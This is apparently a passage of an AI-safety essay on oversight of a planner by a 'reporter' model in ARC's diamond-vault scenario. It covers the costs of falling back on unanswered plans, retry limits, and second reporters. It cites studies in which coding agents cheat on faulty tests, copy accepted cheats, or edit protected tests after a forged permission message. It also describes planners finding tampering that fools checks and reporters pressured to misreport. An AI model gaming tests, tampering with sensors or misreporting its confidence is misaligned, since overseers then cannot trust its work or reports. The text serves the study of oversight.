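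Whether a mentor's policy is learnable depends on how the cases are chosen. A mentor might follow a simple threshold, acting one way below a certain complexity and another way above it. Threshold policies aren't learnable if an opponent can pick each case exactly, but they are if the opponent can choose only the probability distribution that cases are drawn from, and that distribution isn't too concentrated. A planner searching for weak spots would be closer to an opponent who picks each case exactly.

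The person also has to carry out the safe action. In another of Pandya and colleagues' tests, ReGuard advised a driver, played by a language model, instead of steering. Although the researchers gave ReGuard the correct action to recommend, the driver arrived safely in only 64.2 per cent of runs, up from 44.9 per cent without advice. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, it arrived safely in 41.6 per cent.

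Operators can combine fallbacks. *SAGE* describes five graded responses: a normal answer, a limited safe answer, a refusal that points the user elsewhere, an internal review, and an incident procedure that someone outside the system must already have authorised. In the vault, the operators might drop the steel door first, then send the guard to look, and call the owner if the reporter still declines.

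The order matters because the fallback is subject to the same uncertainty as the plan. If the reporter also answers "I don't know" about the steel door and about leaving every actuator still, the execution rule rejects both of these as well as the original plan, yet one of the three will happen anyway. The owner can avoid this by testing the door by hand before any thief arrives, including when the diamond is halfway through a move. The door then belongs to the easy set, and the operators can use it without asking the reporter.

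## How much does falling back cost?

Nobody is known to have built a system with a true reporter, let alone measured how much it loses by falling back. Researchers have studied agents that hand control to a person or a better agent when unsure, but those agents judge their own uncertainty and have no separate component that answers questions about a plan. A simple formula can still show what the loss depends on and which numbers people disagree about.

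### What the operators lose on unanswered plans

Let *r* be the share of plans that get no answer, and *h* the share of those that would have been harmful. Let *G* be the average amount by which a harmless unanswered plan beats the fallback, and *D* the average amount by which a harmful one falls short of it. Per proposed plan, falling back costs on average

*r* × [(1 − *h*)*G* − *hD*]

The first term in the brackets is the value lost, and the second is the harm avoided. If the result is negative, the operators gain by falling back.

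Suppose the planner proposes 1,000 plans and the reporter declines to answer for 50 of them. If all the plans are harmless and each is worth 10 more than the fallback, the operators lose 500 out of a possible 10,000, or 5 per cent. But the unanswered plans may be the novel ones, which may be worth much more. If each of those 50 is worth 200 more than the fallback, the operators lose 10,000 out of 19,500, or about 51 per cent, even though the no-answer rate is still 5 per cent.

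Now suppose that 2 per cent of the unanswered plans, which is one plan in the 50, would have cost 1,000.

| | Unanswered plans worth 10 each | Unanswered plans worth 200 each |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost on 49 harmless plans | 490 | 9,800 |
| Harm avoided on one harmful plan | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Net cost of falling back | −510 | 8,800 |

The operators come out 510 ahead when the plans are worth 10 each, but when the plans are worth 200 each, they end up with about 48 per cent less than if they had run everything. Holding the unanswered plans is better than running them only if *h* is above *G*/(*G* + *D*), which is about 1 per cent for plans worth 10 and 17 per cent for those worth 200. This is the previous section's limit on the probability of harm, applied to a whole group of plans.

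Most of the value may come from novel plans. Operators use a powerful planner to find plans they would not have thought of, rather than obvious ones like dropping a steel door, and those novel plans are the least like the easy set. But a strange plan can be barely better than a familiar one, and nobody seems to have measured how often reporters, or anything like them, decline to answer on the plans that matter most.

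*G* also depends on what the operators can run instead. Suppose whenever the reporter declines to answer about a plan worth 200, the planner can find another plan that gets a trusted yes and is worth 180. The operators then lose 20 on each of the 50 plans, or 1,000 in total, and the loss falls from 51 per cent to about 5 per cent. Much of the dispute over competitiveness is about whether such close substitutes usually exist.

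A system can avoid harm by doing very little, as the most cautious guardrails did in the exploding-bandit game, so a large figure for harm avoided is not always a good sign.

### Long tasks

A small no-answer rate adds up if the reporter has to approve every step. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, all harmless, and the reporter needlessly declines on 0.4 per cent of them, independently of one another. The chance of at least one interruption is

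1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If the reporter needlessly declines 1 per cent of questions, it interrupts about 87 per cent of runs. To interrupt only 5 per cent, it must needlessly decline no more than one question in 3,900. A later section gives the rates that developers have measured for deployed systems.

Real no-answers are unlikely to be independent. If the reporter declines because it has never seen a certain kind of lock, it will probably decline on every step that uses the lock. A rate of 1 per cent could then mean that 5 per cent of runs have 40 interruptions each and the rest have none. The operators would finish far more tasks than if the no-answers were independent, but the tasks they lost might all be of one kind.

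The operators can also ask fewer questions, such as one about the whole plan or one for every twenty steps. But each question then covers more of the plan, so the reporter is more likely to decline to answer it. If it declined a question about twenty steps, all twenty would be held up, and the operators would have to find out which one caused it.

The harm an interruption does depends on whether the task can resume. If the agent has to abandon the task, more than half the runs fail at a 0.4 per cent rate. If someone can resolve the problem in half an hour, the same rate adds an average of 24 minutes to each run, and a 1 per cent rate adds an hour. An extra hour hardly matters in a week-long task, but it doubles the length of a one-hour task. As AI systems get faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the total time.

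### Delay and human review

Reviewing unanswered plans can recover some of the value lost by falling back. Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether a plan is harmful, and each review costs 5. Reviewing all 50 unanswered plans costs 250. If the 49 harmless ones are worth 10 each, the operators recover 490 and gain 240 overall. If they are worth 200 each, the operators gain 9,550 overall.

These figures make review look better than it is, because the most valuable plans may also be the hardest to check. A reviewer might need minutes to check a plan that moves one extra door and a month to check one with forty thousand steps. If the reviewer still can't judge the plan after a month, the operators lose the plan's benefits as well as the money they spent on the review.

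There appears to be no published data on how long people take to review plans when a reporter declines to answer. If each review took half an hour, 50 such plans a day would require 25 hours of work, or just over three people's full working days. A team that could review only 40 a day would fall behind by 10 a day and have a backlog of 300 after 30 days. A new plan would then wait more than a week, which is too late if it was meant to stop a thief that night.

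Checking more carefully reduces errors but takes longer. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) works out this trade-off for an AI that asks a person which of two things they want. The person gives the wrong answer with probability *ε*. The AI asks *k* times and acts if all the answers agree. If they don't, it starts again. Each question multiplies the value of a correct result by a discount factor *γ*, which is slightly below 1. As a share of what an immediate correct result would be worth, the person gets on average

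*γ*ᵏ*p* / (1 − *γ*ᵏ*q*)

where *p* = (1 − *ε*)ᵏ is the chance that every answer is right, and *q* = 1 − *p* − *ε*ᵏ is the chance that they disagree.

| Questions asked | Each question costs 1% (*γ* = 0.99) | Each question costs 10% (*γ* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.768 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.662 |

These figures assume that the person answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time. If the penalty for asking a question is 1 per cent, the AI should ask for confirmation once. If it is 10 per cent, the AI should act on the first answer. The model covers mistakes in what people ask for, not the effects of a plan, and it treats a wrong result as worthless rather than harmful. More checking would be worthwhile if a wrong result could destroy the diamond.

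### Would careful developers fall behind?

ARC has published both a hopeful and a worried view of the cost.

The hopeful view depends on narrow elicitation. Christiano and colleagues think that people would need only "very mundane and unambiguous facts" about possible futures to choose well between them. They mention an AI-built factory in Tanzania that is too complicated for anyone to understand. The people in charge need to know whether it is making tiny drones that will kill everyone, but they don't need to follow how it works. If the planner has many good plans to choose from, it can pick one for which such questions have clear answers.

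Christiano and colleagues also argue that, since people can put off deciding what they want, an overseen AI only has to keep them safe and gain resources and influence for them to use later. An unaligned competitor faces much the same planning problem, since it has to gain resources for later copies of itself. The overseen AI would also need to understand people's near-term preferences, but Christiano and colleagues hope this adds little difficulty. If no AI can plan that far ahead, the overseen AI's inability to do so won't put it behind its competitors.

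This argument works better for vague questions than for the other causes of a no-answer. The ceiling plan has a clear outcome, but the reporter still declines because the case is unfamiliar. A planner can avoid ambiguous outcomes and still propose mostly unfamiliar plans, so the hopeful view also depends on the reporter working well on those plans.

Christiano gives the worried view in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, which considers whether a predictor might forecast a hacked camera without containing any practical way to tell it from a working one. He compares this to Fermat's test for prime numbers, which takes a number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime *n* passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). These pass for a different reason, and somebody who knew only this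 test could not tell them from primes. Mathematicians were in roughly that position for many years before they found better tests.

If camera tampering and real success could not be told apart inside the most capable predictors, no training method could produce a reporter that answered correctly. An honest reporter would have to decline on every plan whose video looked good, and the operators would have to use a weaker predictor or give up the planner. Christiano had no clear example of two mechanisms that can't be told apart, but put only about a 20 per cent chance on a formal version of the opposite claim, that mechanisms can always be told apart, being true and strong enough to rule out camera tampering. Even if that claim is false or too weak, oversight might still succeed through other defences, such as sensors that are harder to fool. Christiano also thought that people might manage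 the problem for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems.

The post raises competitiveness in discussing debate and amplification, two methods in which AI systems help people judge difficult work. Where people using these methods can't tell tampering from success, the result may only be systems that are less capable than their rivals, which is better than being fooled. But Christiano warns that large enough competitiveness problems "may be catastrophic without coordination". The same reasoning applies to a reporter that declines too often. A developer who runs every plan that looks good will outperform one who holds back half of them, at least until something goes wrong, and then the harm may fall on everyone.

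The danger is greater if the losses compound. Suppose two developers start with equal resources and reinvest everything they earn. The careless one grows by 50 per cent a year. If falling back costs the careful one 5 per cent of its earnings, it grows by 47.5 per cent a year and after ten years has about 85 per cent of its rival's resources. If falling back costs 51 per cent, it grows by 24.5 per cent a year and ends up with about 16 per cent. These figures leave out the careless developer's accidents, which would narrow the gap if it had to pay for them.

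If a coordinated rule required every developer to hold unanswered plans, none would fall behind the others, even if holding them cut output by 51 per cent. Society would still go without the value of those plans, and developers would be more tempted to cheat the more output they had to give up. A developer who can gain 5 per cent by breaking the rule is much easier to deter than one who can double its output.

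### Does the cost fall with experience?

When a person resolves a question the reporter declined to answer, the reporter may not need to decline the next one. Most of the evidence on this is theoretical and concerns agents that ask a mentor when they are unsure.

In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the situations into many small sections, so that the right action in one section reveals nothing about the right action in another. Suppose there are a million sections, and the agent faces a hundred million situations but asks only 100,000 questions. It never asks about at least 90 per cent of the sections, and in those it has to guess between two actions. A wrong guess might carry an average catastrophe risk of only one in four million, but the agent makes about 45 million of them, so its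 chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knew the right action in every section would face no risk.

The positive results therefore need assumptions about the world or the mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyses an agent that weighs many models of the world. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95 per cent, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. It hands over to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

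The probability that this agent asks for help goes to zero over time, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads earns twice as much, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But the possibilities the agent starts with must include both the true world and the mentor's way of acting, and no practical computer could run the agent in general. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agent might take to stop asking.

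Plaut and colleagues, and later *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, do give rates. Their agents compare each new situation with those they have already asked about. If the nearest one with the same proposed action is too far away, the agent asks. Over *T* steps, with situations described by *n* features, the number of questions grows at most roughly as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) in the earlier paper and *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) in the later one. Both exponents are below 1, so the share of steps with a question falls towards zero as *T* grows, but it can fall extremely slowly. Leaving out constants, which could make the figures much larger, the bounds give:

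| Features | Share of a million steps with a question, Plaut and colleagues | The same, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* | Steps needed to bring the later bound down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The decline is slow because the agent has to cover the whole space of situations. With ten features, an agent that halves the distance it is willing to generalise over needs to ask roughly a thousand times as many questions. These are upper limits, and a real agent might do much better if its situations fell into a few familiar types. The later paper suggests that a stock of recorded demonstrations could also greatly reduce the number of questions. Operators already have something like this in the easy set, but it covers the simple plans, for which they need the least help.

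Both results also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how far a situation is from those it knows, which the later paper compares to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar cases. The detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested were far from perfect. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar cases, the no-answer rate can't fall below about 1 per cent, however much the agent learns. In the earlier example of a 200-step task, the agent would still be interrupted at least once in about 87 per cent of runs.

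Experiments show that an agent can also waste effort by asking too late. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) used a video game in which the coin was always by the far right wall during training but not in the test. A weak agent asked an expert for its next action whenever it was unusually unsure of its own choice. It did better than an agent without help, even when it asked very rarely. But it asked most often after reaching the right wall, when it had already gone to the wrong place. An agent like this could ask rarely because it fails to notice when it needs help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for a harder version of the problem, in which the agent has to decide when to call on an expert it never worked with in training and whose help it should use sparingly.

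*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) separates questions asked for safety from questions asked to learn. The agent's rewards are always between 0 and 1, but its designers make it treat a large negative reward, −*L*, as possible. Once it has been receiving high rewards, trying anything new offers little gain and risks a large loss. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

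The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from its example. Over the first *T* steps, the number of steps spent in these learning periods grows at most as *T*^(2/3) log *T*. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mentor is still in control about 19 per cent of the time around the millionth step and about 3 per cent around the billionth.

The safety handovers are closer to a reporter's no-answers, and their expected number has a limit however long the agent runs:

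*L*/(1 − *γ*) × ln(1/*w*)

Here *γ* is the discount factor and *w* is the weight the agent initially gives the true description of its world. The limit can be enormous. To guarantee that the agent is never the first to cause some harmful event, *L* has to double with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. If that program is 20 bits long and the true description of the world is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 7 billion handovers, leaving out another constant that would raise it further. The agent also cannot be computed exactly.

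Even if the agent stops asking, caution may still limit what it achieves. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. It will not achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that those mentors are safe.

In the vault, a mentor might only drop doors and send guards. The agent would learn to do both without asking, and the no-answer rate would fall almost to zero because the planner had stopped proposing anything else. If the 50 novel plans were worth 200 each, the operators would still lose nearly all of that 10,000, but a count of unanswered plans would no longer show the loss. They would see it only by comparing the vault's results with those of the unaligned benchmark.

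## What happens if the planner keeps trying until the reporter says yes?

Falling back can mean abandoning the task, and the easiest way to do it less often is to ask the planner for another plan. A planner can produce thousands of candidates before anyone has to act, so the task need not end when the reporter declines to answer. But the operators then run whichever plan the reporter approves, and that plan may be safe or the reporter may be wrong about it. How strongly an approval indicates safety therefore depends on how many plans came before it and how the planner chose them.

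### One reporter, two planners

Suppose 10 per cent of a planner's proposals are harmful, and the reporter approves 60 per cent of good plans and 0.5 per cent of harmful ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it approves 5,400 good plans and 5 harmful ones, so about 0.09 per cent of approved plans are harmful.

If every proposal is an independent draw, asking again does not change that share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let *s* be the chance that a single proposal passes, and *a* the chance that it passes and is good. The chance of ending up with a good plan within *N* tries is

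(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of passing plans that are good, which does not depend on *N*. The second is the chance that at least one plan passes. In this example, one try produces an approved plan 54 per cent of the time and five tries do so 98 per cent of the time, so retrying removes nearly all the fallbacks with almost no loss of safety.

Now suppose the planner learns what passes, so that half its proposals are harmful and the reporter approves 5 per cent of those. Out of 10,000 proposals, the reporter approves 3,000 good plans and 250 harmful ones, so about 7.7 per cent of approved plans are harmful. With the earlier values of 10 for a good plan and −1,000 for a harmful one, the average value of an approved plan falls from about 9 to about −68. If only the share of harmful proposals or only their approval rate had risen, just under 1 per cent of approved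 plans would have been harmful.

This can happen even if the planner isn't aiming at harm. *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when somebody blocks a search's best option, the search tends to land on a similar option that meets the same goal but falls just outside the block. If the reporter rejects the screen plan, the next candidate might use a mirror, and the one after that a recorded video. The essay says to expect this wherever there are too many similar options to list, and recommends approving known good categories over blocking known bad ones. The execution rule already does that, since a plan needs a yes to run, but the planner can still find plans that the reporter approves too readily.

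A more capable planner may also get more of its harmful plans approved without learning anything about the reporter. Iyengar looked at 17 language models whose programs had to pass a fixed set of tests, and used a larger set to judge whether the programs were correct. The smaller set passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's passing programs can still be correct more often, because it writes fewer wrong ones. Operators who measured the false-approval rate with last year's planner may greatly underestimate the rate for this year's.

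Feedback can also change what agents propose. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which only forbidden code could pass. About 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams also told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Of the agents who then saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. These agents faced a test rather than a reporter, and the result depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

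### When no good plan can pass

Some tasks may be so novel that every good plan draws a no-answer. Suppose 10 per cent of the proposals for such a task are harmful and 5 per cent of those pass. Each try then has a 0.5 per cent chance of producing an approved plan, and that plan is always harmful. After 200 tries, the chance that the reporter has approved a harmful plan is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The reporter is no less accurate on the last try than on the first, but the planner has given it 200 chances to make a mistake, and each correct answer only led the planner to try again.

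Operators won't usually know which kind of task they have. Suppose 1 per cent of tasks are like this one and the rest are like the first example, before the planner learned anything. The number of tries then says a good deal about the approval:

| Try on which a plan passes | Share of those plans that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1% |
| 5th | 0.3% |
| 10th | 9% |
| 15th | 82% |
| 20th | Over 99% |

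Nearly all ordinary tasks get an approval in the first few tries, so the tasks that reach a fifteenth try are mostly ones where only a harmful plan can pass.

The same pattern appears in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to eight answers per problem from a language model and automatically checked each one against the known final answer, which a reporter would not have. Even so, the checker can pass an answer with unsound reasoning. Human experts then regraded 100 passing answers from each of three groups. They judged 28 per cent wrong when the model had passed within two attempts, 35 per cent when it took three or four, and 49 per cent when it took five to eight.

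Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked how many tries are worth making. They let models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then scored a correct program as 1 and applied a penalty for a wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they did not count the computation used by extra tries. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. Errors built up at very different rates across models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason why.

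It's less clear whether planners also try harder to game a check when the task is hard. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports more gaming at higher difficulty for most of its models and puzzle games. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which uses software tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, models cheated more on tasks that were originally easier. But no honest solution could pass those tests at any difficulty, so a harder task gave models no extra reason to cheat and more code to understand before they could.

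### Primes and impostors

Christiano's comparison with prime numbers, from the previous section, also shows how a search can find cases that a test wrongly passes. A number *n* passes Fermat's test if dividing *aⁿ* by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*, and the composite number 561 passes for every *a*, just as a prime does.

The reason lies in its factors, 3, 11 and 17. Dividing *a*² by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, unless *a* is a multiple of 3. Since 560 is 2 × 280, *a*⁵⁶⁰ also leaves 1, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. The same is true for 11, because 10 divides 560, and for 17, because 16 does. If *a* is a multiple of one of these primes, *a* and *a*⁵⁶¹ both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by it. So *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* also leave the same remainder when divided by 561. *ghostbusting old factoring ideas* (2013), a blog post on the history of the subject, gives the general condition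 that *n* is a product of different primes and, for each prime *p* among them, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1. Composite numbers that meet this condition are called *Carmichael numbers*.

The test works very well on numbers that haven't been selected to pass it. The textbook section *probable primes* reports that 171 numbers pass with *a* = 2, and only three of them (341, 561 and 645) are composite. Of those three, 341 and 645 fail with *a* = 3.

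Now suppose somebody who knows only this test wants a prime whose digits add up to 12. None exists, because every number with that digit sum is a multiple of 3. The search rejects 49 numbers, starting with 39, 48 and 57, before it reaches 561, which passes. Three of the 171 numbers that passed earlier were impostors, but now all of those that pass are, because the extra requirement rules out every prime and leaves an impostor in. Christiano's version is less extreme and uses a property that is rare among primes and common among composites.

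In the vault, a good-looking video corresponds to passing the Fermat test. Both a diamond that is really there and a thief's well-made fake can produce one. The further property is whatever else the operators ask of the plan, such as being cheap or working against a very skilled thief. If few plans that actually protect the diamond can meet those demands and many kinds of tampering can, the planner will tend to return a plan that tampers.

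One better test for primes, the Rabin–Miller test, also checks the steps on the way to *a*ⁿ⁻¹. If a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime, the number itself must leave 1 or −1. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67 when divided by 561, and 67² is 4,489, which leaves 1, so 561 cannot be prime.

In his post for ARC, Christiano worries that training might find the equivalent of Fermat's test inside a predictor but never the equivalent of Rabin–Miller. The stronger tests look similar to Fermat's but are more complicated, and he knows of no automatic way to get from one to the other. For some predictors, there may be no efficient test to find, either by training or by studying the predictor's workings. In Christiano's words, such a predictor "doesn't know" whether the diamond or a fake produced the video, so it could not answer honestly.

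An honest reporter would then have to decline on every plan with a good video. Every task would be like the novel one above, where any yes is a mistake, so retrying until the reporter says yes could only lead to a mistake. Christiano thinks this situation would be very strange, but he is unwilling to excuse it just because the AI didn't know what it was doing, since people would end up just as disempowered.

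One suggestion Christiano makes for this case is that people might make the sensors hard enough to fool that a plan would almost never do it by accident. Tampering would then require a planner that was in some sense trying to tamper, and perhaps the planner could tell the difference even if the predictor couldn't. Christiano regards that last step as the main obstacle. There is also always a simple plan that leads to tampering, which is to build another agent and have it do the work.

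### Limiting the number of tries

The simplest safeguard is to limit the number of proposals per task. With at most *N* tries, any given plan is at most *N* times as likely to run as it would be if the operators ran a single random proposal. So if one proposal in 2,000 is both harmful and able to pass, ten tries carry at most a 0.5 per cent risk of running a harmful plan, whichever plans the reporter misjudges.

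Quantilizers, a design by Jessica Taylor, rest on similar reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment group, announced the design in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top tenth of a trusted set of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one, so no option is more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from the whole set.

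The price is the good plans that a few more tries would have found. For the two kinds of task above:

| Tries allowed | Ordinary tasks left without an approved plan | Novel tasks in which a harmful plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 4.9% |
| 200 | Almost none | 63% |

If 1 per cent of tasks are novel, a good plan gains 10, a harmful one loses 1,000 and the fallback is worth nothing, then the best limit is six. The seventh try loses slightly more on the novel tasks than it gains on the ordinary ones. (A later section covers the limits that products use.)

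This works only if the operators count every question the planner asks the reporter. ARC's imaginary planner scores every possible sequence of actions and submits the best. If it consults the reporter while scoring, it submits one plan after millions of tries. The factor of *N* also assumes that the planner draws from the same range of plans each time. A planner that adjusts to each rejection could reach a harmful plan much sooner.

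### A stricter threshold with each try

Operators could instead let the planner keep submitting proposals but require more confidence each time. Suppose they set the threshold so that the reporter approves at most 0.5 per cent of harmful plans on the first try, 0.25 per cent on the second, and half the previous limit on each later try. The total risk of approving a harmful plan then stays below 1 per cent however many times the planner tries, even if every proposal is harmful.

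Good plans also become less likely to pass, so later tries become nearly useless. The permitted rates soon become too small to check, too. By the tenth try the permitted rate is about 0.001 per cent, and to be 95 per cent confident of it the operators would need to see the reporter reject some 300,000 plans they knew to be harmful.

Results from software agents support raising the threshold as the number of attempts grows. Iyengar chose thresholds for a language model that judges proposed repairs to programs. For a single attempt, using no filter worked best, because a threshold of 0.5 threw out correct repairs and cut the share of problems solved from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent. A lenient threshold worked best for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more. Iyengar counted a wrong repair as no worse than no repair, but in the vault a harmful plan is far worse than missing a good one, so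 even the first threshold should be high.

Thresholds need resetting whenever the planner changes. With 16 of 19 automatic scorers, wrong answers from a larger model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90 per cent of each model's correct answers passed. But a threshold can't catch a plan that the reporter is confidently wrong about. Similarly, repeating Fermat's primality test with more values of *a* makes it stricter, but the composite number 561 still passes every time.

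### A second reporter outside the search

A plan approved after a long search may have passed because of a quirk in the reporter that the planner searched against. The operators can keep a second reporter that the planner never queries, and show it only the plan that the first one approved. In the example where 7.7 per cent of approved plans are harmful, a second reporter with the original error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would reduce that share to about 0.07 per cent. It would also reject 40 per cent of the good plans that had passed the first.

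Two reporters are unlikely to err independently. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote over nine judge calls accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single call on those problems, and about a quarter fewer on a set of hard science questions. If a third of the harmful plans that fool the first reporter also fool the second, and the second passes every good plan, the harmful share falls only to 2.7 per cent, which is still too high for an idle vault. In the experiment by Rao and colleagues, AI judges found roughly a quarter to a half as many false passes as people did. The second reporter should therefore differ from the first in kind, as the Rabin–Miller test differs from the Fermat test.

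The second reporter also has to stay out of the search. If the planner can try again each time the second reporter objects, it's searching for a plan that gets past both reporters. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who saw those cheats on the shared record went on to cheat. An objection from the second reporter should end the task or send it to a person, without revealing to the planner what was wrong.

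Hiding a check also makes honest work harder. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from coding agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents solved fewer ordinary problems because they could no longer use the tests to work out what the program should do.

### Stopping the task

A run of no-answers is evidence that the task is novel. If 1 per cent of tasks are novel, the chance that the current one is novel rises to about 32 per cent after five failed tries and about 96 per cent after ten. At that point it makes sense to stop asking for plans and find out why none of them pass.

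Planners seem to cheat less when they can stop. Zhong and colleagues let coding agents submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed. This raised the agents' success on ordinary problems from 80 to 83 per cent, and their cheating on one set of impossible problems from 33 to 38 per cent. When the researchers then let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

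Newer models may need less encouragement. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave similar impossible tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and none of them edited the protected tests when nothing in the prompt suggested they were allowed to. Under strict instructions, Fable reported the problem to a person every time. However, there were at most seven runs of each kind. GPT-5.6 Sol also edited the tests in two of seven runs when it was given a full set of tools and a forged permission message. In all these experiments, the model that does the work also decides whether to stop. Operators who follow the execution rule would do better to have separate software count the failures and end the task.

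Stopping takes up people's time, much of it on false alarms. Out of 1,000 tasks, stopping after five failures would send people about 20 ordinary tasks and 10 novel ones. Waiting for ten failures would reduce the ordinary tasks to fewer than one, but it would double the risk on the novel ones. For a truly novel task, the operators lose nothing by giving up the remaining tries, because none of them could have produced a good plan. Even if 1 per cent of the good plans for such a task could pass, about 36 per cent of the approvals would still be harmful.

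The stop should also cover similar tasks. Suppose the vault's owner brings the planner a hundred versions of the same novel problem, and the planner makes five tries at each. No task exceeds its limit, but the reporter has judged 500 proposals, and the chance that it has approved at least one harmful plan is about 92 per cent.

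## Does pressure to answer more often make a reporter less honest?

Asking the planner for more proposals doesn't change the reporter. Operators who want it to decline less often can also change the reporter or how they use it. Developers can reward it during training for definite answers, or train several reporters and deploy the one that blocks the fewest plans. Staff can lower the confidence at which an answer counts as a yes.

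Lowering the threshold doesn't in itself make a reporter less honest. If the reporter gives a plan a 96 per cent chance of being safe, that figure is as accurate as it was under the old threshold. Acting on the plan may still be a mistake. If a harmless plan gains 10, a harmful one loses 1,000 and the fallback is to leave the vault idle, the plan is worth about −30 on average. But anyone can look up the new threshold and restore the old one. The effects of training and selection are harder to notice, because the official threshold can stay at 99 per cent while the reporter starts to give that figure to riskier plans.

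A reporter under pressure to answer more often might guess, answering yes when the predictor's computation leaves real doubt, or misreport, answering yes when the predictor has computed a theft. A guess can be honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, which requires only the most probable answer. But a guess isn't enough for the execution rule, because the operators take a yes to mean that the probability of harm is below their limit. Nearly all the evidence on both problems comes from language models that answer questions or write programs. None of these models reads a predictor's computation, so every conclusion about reporters is an inference.

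### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing and none by leaving a blank, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever *p* is above zero.

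They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. An answer then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. Operators who want 99 per cent confidence would set *t* = 0.99 and deduct 99 points. That is close to the vault's real stakes, since a harmful plan loses 100 times what a harmless one gains.

Suppose the developers find the reporter too hesitant and add a bonus of 10 points for any definite answer. An answer then earns *p* − 99(1 − *p*) + 10 on average, which is above zero when *p* is above 0.89. Although the bonus is only about a tenth of the 99-point penalty, the reporter now gains by approving plans with a 10 per cent chance of harm, ten times what the operators meant to allow.

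| Scoring scheme | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only right answers count | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| An error costs 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| An error costs 99 | 1 | −99 | 0 | 99% |
| An error costs 99, with a bonus of 10 for answering | 11 | −89 | 0 | 89% |
| An error costs 99, and declining earns 0.5 | 1 | −99 | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| An error costs 99, and declining earns 1 | 1 | −99 | 1 | Never |

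The scheme is much more sensitive to rewards for declining than to rewards for answering. One point for "I don't know" is enough to remove the reporter's reason to answer, while it would take a bonus of 99 points to make it answer everything.

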